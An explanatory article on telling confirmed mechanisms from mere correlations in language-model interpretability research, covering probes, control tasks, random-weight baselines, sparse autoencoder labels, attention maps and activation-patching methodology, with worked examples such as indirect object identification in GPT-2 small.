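# How to tell a confirmed mechanism from a correlation in studies of how language models work

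## What a claim about a mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field usually study large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting the next piece of it. Engineers design the procedure for training a model, but nobody writes the computations it learns, so researchers have to work them out by measurement and experiment. They usually report a mechanism claim, a statement that named parts of the model produce a behaviour in a specified way.

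Some claims about mechanisms rest on a correlation between a model's internals and its output, and others on experiments in which researchers change the internals and record what happens. Very few are confirmed, meaning that they have held up under interventions, matched controls, tests against named rival explanations and fresh data, with effects measured precisely enough to matter. Behaviour that depends on where a fact appears in the text is a good case for learning to tell these levels of evidence apart, because researchers have proposed, narrowed and disputed its causes in detail.

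### The parts of a language model

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates these lists in a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

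The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer adds the output of two kinds of component to the activation it receives. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each token so far and copies information in proportion to the weights. The other component, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the activation of the final token (here the question mark) determines the probabilities for the next token, which should be "Ann". Whatever the model has computed about the answer must have reached that final position by then, which is why many experiments focus on it.

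One possible claim about the mechanism for this prompt is that the model identifies "pie" as being in the second clause, carries that positional information to the final token, and uses it to retrieve the name from that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism and describe it as the prevailing view. The claim asserts that the final activation contains information about position, that this information affects the output, and that it is why the model output "Ann" on this occasion. Each of these assertions needs its own kind of evidence.

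### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, with the rule that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

*Association* is the lowest level, where researchers only observe whether A goes with B. In the position example, they would run the model on many prompts like the one about Pete and Ann, save the final activation each time, note which clause held the answer, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. If the probe picks the right clause on new prompts, the strongest claim this supports is that the position of the answer can be decoded from this activation. It does not show that the model represents the position there, or uses it. Something in an earlier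 layer may affect both the activation and the output, making them vary together even if the activation contributes nothing to the output.

At the level of *intervention*, the question is whether changing A changes B. Answering it requires an experiment in which researchers set the activation themselves and let the rest of the model run as usual. Suppose the model reads a second prompt, "Tom loves tea, Sue loves ale. Who loves tea?", whose answer is in the first clause. Researchers save the final activation from that run and insert it while the model processes the prompt about Pete and Ann. If the activation encodes "first clause", the output should change from "Ann" to "Pete", a name that does not appear in the second prompt.

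Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran similar swaps with longer lists and nine models. In one small model, with lists of 20 clauses, the output followed the inserted position when it was near the beginning or end of the list, but much less often when it was in the middle. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect from a narrower edit. Its prompts state what various boxes contain, and one direction in the model's activations tracks the order in which the boxes appear. After shifts along that direction, a model that had read that box Z contains the coffee assigned the stone or the map to that box instead.

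Such results support the claim that replacing this activation changes which entry the model outputs on the tested prompts. They do not show that the activation belongs to *the* mechanism, since other components might produce the same change, or that the effect occurs on untested kinds of prompt.

A *counterfactual* claim is about a single run that has already happened. Suppose the model read the prompt about Pete and Ann and output "Ann". A counterfactual claim would be that, for this prompt on this run, a different final activation would have changed the answer to "Pete". To support it using Pearl's method, researchers first use the record of the run to infer the background conditions that helped produce it. They then change the activation and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Even if they can do all this, their conclusion covers only that run. Joshi and colleagues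 argue that ordinary activation patching, the name for swaps of this kind, makes the change but lacks a model of what to hold fixed. In their view, most counterfactual claims in the field are really claims about interventions.

A language model, unlike a patient in a medical trial, can process exactly the same input again. If it always outputs its most probable token, rerunning it with one altered activation comes close to the counterfactual, because no randomness differs between the runs. But models often sample their tokens at random, and then a changed output may reflect only a different draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses this by inferring random draws that fit the observed text and reusing them after the intervention. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide. A rerun also doesn't show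 whether the *position* made the difference, because the swap replaces the whole list of numbers and everything else it carries.

### What exactly a study measures

Much confusion disappears once researchers name their *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study tries to measure. Write h for the final activation, c for the clause that holds the answer and y for the model's output. The estimand of a probe is the probability that a classifier g recovers the clause from the activation:

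P(g(h) = c)

An ablation removes an activation's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value, h₀. Its estimand is a difference between two averages over prompts, where M is a score for the correct answer:

average M(y) in normal runs − average M(y) under do(h := h₀)

Pearl's "do" marks a value that the researcher has set rather than one that occurred by itself. The probe's estimand omits the output y, and the ablation's omits the clause c, so a probe can be 99% accurate even if the ablation has no effect, or perform at chance even if the ablation has a large effect.

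Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, represents information that it uses for some questions but not others. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with one of 15 traits apiece, and trained probes on activations from layer 45 of 64. The probes recovered a character's trait almost perfectly from the tokens describing that character, and with high accuracy from the tokens describing the next one. Yet to answer questions of plain recall, such as the name of the tall character, the model relied only on the tokens describing that character. It used the copy on the next character's tokens for questions about order, such as who came after Alice. The estimand must therefore name the behaviour before we can say whether a model "uses" some information.

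### How papers word their claims

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues report a pilot study of whether the wording of published claims matches the level of their evidence. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers published from 2021 to 2026. Under human oversight, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 gave each claim two grades on Pearl's scale, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. A claim had a gap if its wording was graded higher than its method. "Is decodable from" counted as association and "causally affects" as intervention. "Encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" (a set of connected components that jointly produce a behaviour) counted as counterfactual.

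Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their evidence supported (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In 41.1% of claims the wording was one level too high, typically because the paper described a patching experiment as the discovery of "the circuit". In 12.4% it was two levels too high, for example when a paper presented a probe result as a statement about what the model "encodes". The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the overstatement.

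These figures are uncertain, however. The rate fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting a gap in 12 claims where it rested only on a definite article or a customary verb. Seven language models repeated the grading from a fixed prompt and found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found gaps in 42%, well below its own earlier result. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, short of the 0.6 that the team had set in advance. The verb "encodes" is especially hard to grade because the grading rules put it at the counterfactual level, while a checklist for practitioners in the same appendix puts it at association. A probe result phrased with that verb is therefore either two levels too strong or exactly right, depending on which of the two is used.

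The team chose papers to cover the main types of method but did not formally stratify the sample. About half of the claims in these papers can be read as stronger than the methods support. The findings may still be true, and several groups have independently replicated one of the papers that made such claims.

### Degrees of confirmation

Pearl's levels classify evidence by kind but don't measure how much of it there is. A single swap on one set of prompts and a result that several methods reproduce in several models may both count as interventions. Mechanistic Validity, an online project without named authors, last updated in May 2026, proposes one way to grade the difference. Its *Verdicts* sets out five tiers, each adding requirements to the one before.

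| Tier | What researchers must show | An example the project gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined entity, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement; no causal evidence | Probe results without an intervention |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablation of a random set of equal size, and by enough to matter | The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small |
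| 3. Mechanistically supported | The parts reproduce the behaviour largely by themselves; the effect is much larger on this behaviour than on others; it holds across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds | A circuit for comparing numbers |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree; the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size; at least two of three independent predictions come true | Induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence |
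| 5. Validated (within scope) | The function of every component, a new numerical prediction that comes true after researchers state it, and a tested boundary beyond which the mechanism fails | A one-layer model trained on modular addition |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence sets its tier, which later work can lower. The circuit in the second row completes sentences such as "Mary gave a book to" with the right name. It appeared to reproduce the behaviour by itself when researchers replaced all other activations with their averages. When the replacements were values from other prompts instead, the circuit's score fell below 0.50. Mechanistic Validity places most published findings at this second tier.

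Two verdicts lie outside the scale. "Disconfirmed" is for claims whose predictions have failed or whose effect came from the method of measurement. "Underdetermined" is for evidence that fits several mechanisms about equally well. In the project's example, a circuit that fills in argument names in code documentation may track which name belongs to which argument, or it may copy from a fixed distance back in the text, and the experiment that would distinguish these two mechanisms has not been done.

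The scheme has unresolved problems. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported". It also says no published paper has reached the top tier, but the page on verdicts places two studies of toy models there. The meaning of "necessary" also varies. The project accepts an ablation with a sufficiently large average effect as proof of necessity, and Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of average performance that an ablation removes. For Joshi and colleagues, necessity is a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which an average cannot establish. Unless the researchers have examined individual prompts, it is safest to read "necessary" in a paper on circuits as a claim about averages.

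No scheme for evaluating claims about mechanisms is generally accepted. Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge and propose five dimensions of evaluation, including completeness and stability. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction in advance, test it blind on models they have not yet examined, and only then intervene. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no widespread agreement on what good standards are. As an example of the consequences, they cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper showed that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

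## Checking what a correlation shows

Most research on a mechanism starts with a correlation, because correlations are easy to collect. Researchers run a model on many texts, record its activations and look for patterns. They may train a probe on the activations, map which tokens the attention heads attend to, or label the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. All of these methods give evidence of association, the lowest of Pearl's levels.

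The usual mistake is to credit the model with a pattern that comes from the text or the measuring tool. Researchers check for this with baselines, repeating the analysis in a setting where the proposed explanation cannot be true and seeing how much of the result remains.

### Probes, shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe's accuracy on new prompts shows that a label, such as which clause holds the answer, can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't show that the model computed the label and stored it there, which is what researchers usually hope to find. The probe may have succeeded by chance, or it may have computed the label itself from simpler information, such as which words are present. The information may also have been in the input text and passed through the network in a way that would happen even without training.

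Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance. Researchers assign the labels to the activations at random, retrain the probe and repeat this many times to see what accuracy chance alone produces. Any serious result should pass this test, but so will some uninteresting ones. Suppose a probe has only memorised which words are nouns and which are verbs. After shuffling, a word like "table" may be labelled a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so memorising words no longer helps and accuracy falls to chance. The original probe therefore passes the test, although it has learned only a list of words.

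Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter baseline for this case. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then compute the probe's selectivity:

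selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This second probe can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost any word, so its accuracy on the real task, though slightly higher, is poor evidence that the activations contain anything about grammar beyond the identity of the word.

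Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in this method by testing a probe that works through prompts. The probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. It was therefore the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about random labels, and that any success must therefore come from the probe. Each random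 label depends on the word, however, and most activations contain plenty of information about the word. A high control score can therefore reflect the activation as well as the probe. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check, and it remains useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

When a pattern depends on position in the text, a probe may use position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes use activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation comes.

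The paper uses two controls. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that only position remains informative. The paper scores probes by how reliably they rank a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they detect something beyond position.

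### The same analysis on an untrained network

A third baseline, unlike shuffled labels and control tasks, changes the network itself. Researchers replace its weights with random values, like those it had before training, and repeat the whole analysis. Any result that still appears cannot be due to something the model learned.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for this baseline in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with an example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

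The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, a widely used language model, with all its weights randomised. Méloux and colleagues ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen, even though the network had learned nothing about films or feelings. A likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so the probe can learn which words go with praise. If so, the probe's predictions, unlike the salmon result, rest on real information about the text, and collecting more sentences would only make the result look stronger.

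The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers choose a score, such as probe accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well as the trained one, is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used the test to compare trained BERT with 20 random copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. For parts of speech, it distinguished only the middle layers.

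The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it looks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so a layer must beat all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained network's advantage over the random ones did grow in the later layers. A few hundred random networks would give a fairer test.

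It also matters which weights researchers randomise. In an experiment on place names, the team kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and randomised only the layers that follow. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude better than guessing, and the trained layers clearly outperformed the random ones only towards the end of the network. If the team had randomised everything, they would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

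Méloux and colleagues call removing such false findings a very low bar. A probe that passes this test has detected something that depends on training, but the model doesn't necessarily use what the probe detected.

### Labels for features from sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that researchers have chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders search for features without being told what to find. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, … and rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of them:

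x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

There are many more directions than numbers in x, but for any one token nearly all the weights z are zero. Each direction and its weight form a latent, which may correspond to something the model represents. Researchers hope each latent will be active for one recognisable concept.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so language models usually label them. One model receives the passages where a latent is most active and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model receives only the description and predicts which other passages activate the latent. Its success rate is the label's score. A high score shows that the description is a good predictor of when the latent is active, but not whether the latent reflects something the model being studied learned or a regularity already in the text, or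 whether that model uses the latent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomised Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and several randomised versions of it, then scored the labels of 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, which gave each token fresh random numbers every time it occurred. This suggests that representing each token consistently is enough to produce latents with good labels, even when the network has learned nothing.

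The latents did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. The team concludes that the label scores do not capture this difference, and does not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. In the smallest models, though, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that label scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

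Later work randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. If good scores require learned features, these constrained autoencoders should do much worse than fully trained ones. But they came close on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding a single latent that predicts a given concept (0.69 against 0.72), and they matched the fully trained ones on editing facts by changing latents (0.73 against 0.72).

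However, these headline figures overstate how well random directions perform. In the best-performing version, training can move each direction as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned one. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations contain 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions could not move, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, which is surprisingly good for random directions but noticeably lower than the 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

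Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four standard designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance, but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth design recovered 43% of them.

Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and keep only the features that reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that perfect label scores were about 4.5 times as common among features that reappear as among the rest. Descriptions of the unstable features often concern letter patterns, capitals or punctuation, while those of the stable features more often concern how words function in context. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the features an untrained network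 can produce are simple and tied to specific tokens.

Repeating only the scoring is much less informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder with five different random seeds, and the label score varied by only about 0.5%. But a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check several other measures for this problem using artificial activations with known features, but not label scores, because they need real text.

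### Attention maps and the repeated word

An attention map shows how much weight attention heads give to each token in a text, often averaged over heads or prompts.

A high attention weight on "Ann" does not show what the head copies or whether the copy affects the output, since later layers may not use it or may cancel it. After the first few layers, the activation at "Ann" also contains information from other words, so the head may be copying that information instead. And because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy must still put weight somewhere. Models often put much of it on the first tokens of a text, which researchers call attention sinks.

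Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gives an unusually clear comparison of attention evidence and behavioural evidence about the same effect. The prompts begin with a noun repeated up to 30 times, and the two versions differ only in where Wang measures the probability that the noun comes next. One measures it directly after the repeated nouns, and the other measures it after a full stop and the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". The paper calls these measurements probes, but they are prompts and involve no classifier.

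Directly after the block, the noun's probability rises with the number of copies and levels off at about 20 copies. One clause later, it peaks early and then falls as the number of copies grows. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averages 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. Wang ran the displaced version on 13 open models, with 182 to 258 nouns each, and the adjacent version on three of them. Eleven of the 13 predict the next token. The other two, both versions of ModernBERT, are masked models, which fill in a blank and can use the text on both sides.

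Wang measures the decline for each noun as a proportion of its highest probability:

drop = (highest probability − probability at 30 copies) / highest probability

The average drop ranges from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B (95% confidence interval 0.114 to 0.164) to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B (0.706 to 0.761). The drop can never be negative, because the highest probability is taken over a set that includes 30 copies, and any unevenness in a noun's curve makes it positive. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, has a drop of 0.138 even though its average curve never turns down. Wang stresses that the interval excludes zero in all 13 models, but this is less impressive than it sounds when the drop can't fall below zero.

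The size of the drops is better evidence. In the other 12 models, every drop is at least 0.327 and the average curve turns down before 30 copies. That result is for the sentence opening quoted above, and it is not equally strong for the four others Wang tried. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average curve turns down only for the quoted opening. In tests with Spanish, Chinese, German and French nouns, the average curve turned down in 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and opening.

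The case becomes stronger still when Wang changes the input. In four models, five other blocks replaced the 30 copies.

| Block before the new sentence | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 3 copies of the noun | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| 30 words related in meaning | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
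| 30 random nouns | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "table" 30 times | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No block | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The values are the noun's average probability at the end of the new sentence. Unlike the drop, the difference between 3 and 30 copies could have been positive or negative. Three copies gave a higher probability than 30 in ModernBERT-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with intervals for the difference that exclude zero. The interval for Qwen2.5-7B includes zero. In OLMo-2-7B, 30 copies gave a higher probability than 3, because that model's probability peaks at 10 copies.

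Wang concludes from the other rows that exact repetition, not text length, drives the effect. The rows do show that the noun itself has to appear. But they cannot rule out length as the cause of the decline, because when the noun never appears, its probability doesn't rise and so can't fall back. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a better test of length. The prompt states the noun once as an answer, adds a growing block of other words, and then asks for the answer again. The rise and fall did not appear when the block contained random nouns or repetitions of "table", but a smaller drop remained in three of the four models when it contained copies of the noun itself.

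Wang also tested whether the opening sentence simply favours a new word. Openings that require the old one, such as "The word repeated above is", still produced the rise and fall in all four models. These are experiments on the input, because Wang sets the number of copies, the wording and the place of measurement. They support a causal claim about behaviour: in most of these models, adding copies beyond the peak makes the noun less likely one clause later.

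For ten nouns, Wang recorded how much attention the answer position gives the block in the last layer. Attention per copy broadly falls as copies accumulate, but total attention to the block grows in the three next-token models, so the fall per copy doesn't mean that they attend less to the word overall. Between 3 and 30 copies, total attention rises from about 0.11 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.06 to 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.03 to 0.24 in OLMo-2-7B. In all three, it keeps growing after the noun's probability has begun to fall. In ModernBERT-large, it stays roughly flat.

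Neither measure rises and then falls as the behaviour does, and Wang never changes the attention to see whether the probability changes too. Wang therefore calls this evidence correlational, and lists several mechanisms that would fit it, including attention sinks and a learned preference for recent text. The paper's measurements cannot distinguish them, as Wang acknowledges. To do so, researchers would have to block attention to the copies or alter the activation at the answer.

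### Finding candidates and excluding claims

A large model has too many activations and heads for researchers to alter every combination of them, so correlations are useful for choosing where to intervene. For instance, Bogdan and Lindsey's probes located two copies of a character's traits, which made it possible to ask which copy the model uses for which question.

Correlational evidence can also count against a claim, without any intervention, when information the claim requires seems to be missing. For example, if a model retrieves a name by the position of its clause, that position must be available where the retrieval takes place. If a thorough search doesn't find it there, the claim is less likely to be true.

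To show that information is missing from an activation, researchers need a powerful probe, because a linear probe may fail to detect information in a more complicated form. They should also show that the same probe succeeds where the information is known to be present. For positive findings, Hewitt and Liang instead recommend restricted probes, because a powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that preserves its input.

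Wang's attention measurements also rule out one simple explanation of the decline in the three next-token models, that the model gives the block a fixed amount of attention, which more and more copies have to share. The total would then stay constant, but it grew at least fourfold. In a check of every layer with 50 nouns, attention per copy was also higher at most depths than equal sharing would allow.

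## Changing the model's internals to test a cause

Once researchers have used correlations to identify an activation or an attention head as a possible cause, they can test it by intervening on it. The result depends on which value they insert, where they insert it and how they score the output.

### Setting up a patching experiment

Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from *indirect object identification*, a task where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified which attention heads produce the answer in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

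Researchers first choose a behaviour and a way to measure it. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

Measures other than logit difference can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the top answer. They advise computing several measures and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree.

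Researchers next choose a pair of prompts, a *clean* one that produces the behaviour and a *corrupted* one that doesn't. The difference between them determines what the experiment can detect. Patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" reveals components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt reveals components that deal with the language. The experiment will miss any component that responds identically to both prompts, however important it is.

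Well-chosen pairs of sentences can show whether a signal carries position or content. In GPT-2 small, some heads detect that a name such as "John" has occurred twice and pass a signal to later heads. This signal might contain the name itself or the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced the detecting heads' output with output from sentences with different position information. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the later heads directly. When the replacement came from sentences with other names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8% as much. The signal therefore mostly carries position.

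Researchers must also choose which component to change and at which tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing the whole activation at one layer and position first, then single heads. The most fine-grained version, *path patching*, changes only what one component receives from another. It can show whether a head affects the output directly or through a second head.

The experiment itself takes three runs. The model processes the clean prompt while researchers save its activations, then the corrupted prompt, and then the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the gap that the patch closes, where LD is the logit difference:

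normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 on the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so "John" is the correct answer and the difference is −3. Patching one head raises it to −1.5. The effect is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so the patch closes a quarter of the gap.

Suppose another patch simply damages the model, so that it no longer favours either name. The logit difference is then 0 and the normalised effect is 0.5, twice that of the useful head. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the logit of each name separately.

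### Choosing the replacement value

Ablations differ in what replaces a component's output. *Zero ablation* uses zero, which is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output having its usual size. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template. This removed information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. *Resample ablation* uses the output from another prompt, so it is activation patching used to destroy a behaviour instead of restoring it.

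Some replacement values put the model in states it would never enter on its own. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that both zeros and averages are too far from activations that can occur. Random noise has the same problem. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt about a fact, adding noise to the embeddings of its subject and swapping the subject for a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, which suggested that those layers were important for recalling facts. Swapping the subject produced a much weaker peak, and across settings the peak from noise was two to five times as high. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps to identify the indirect object look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise.

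Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. Take a component whose activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 for the clean value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. Researchers can report two very different interventions as "ablating" this component. Replacing the activation with a dataset average of 5 gives a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite answer.

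*Steering* adds a direction v to an activation h, scaled by a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The steering direction is often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. The experiment described earlier, in which shifting activations changed which object a model assigned to a box, was of this type. Steering can show that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction in normal use, particularly if the effect appears only at strengths that never occur naturally. Conversely, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a direction that a probe reads accurately may fail to steer the model.

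### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can test whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour by replacing it with a corrupted activation in a clean run. To test whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, they patch it into a corrupted run.

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. They could form an OR gate, where either one is enough, or an AND gate, where both are necessary.

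| Components working | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs |
| Only A | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour fails |
| Only B | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour fails |
| Neither | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

In the OR gate, either A or B is sufficient to produce the behaviour, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that both are irrelevant, even though removing both stops the behaviour. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run would show that both matter. In the AND gate, removing either component stops the behaviour, which shows that both matter, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back.

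A component can pass a sufficiency test without being the whole mechanism, because a late component already contains the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", even though the neuron needs the head in a clean run. The result identifies one stage that all the relevant information has passed through, but not the stages before it.

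### Backup heads and self-repair

The indirect object circuit contains something close to an OR gate. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together find the names, suppress the one that occurs twice and output the other. Three *name mover* heads carry out most of the final step by attending to that other name and copying it to the output. The team expected the behaviour to disappear when they removed all three, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which contribute little to this step in the intact model, supplied the name instead.

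In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same redundancy with their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout.

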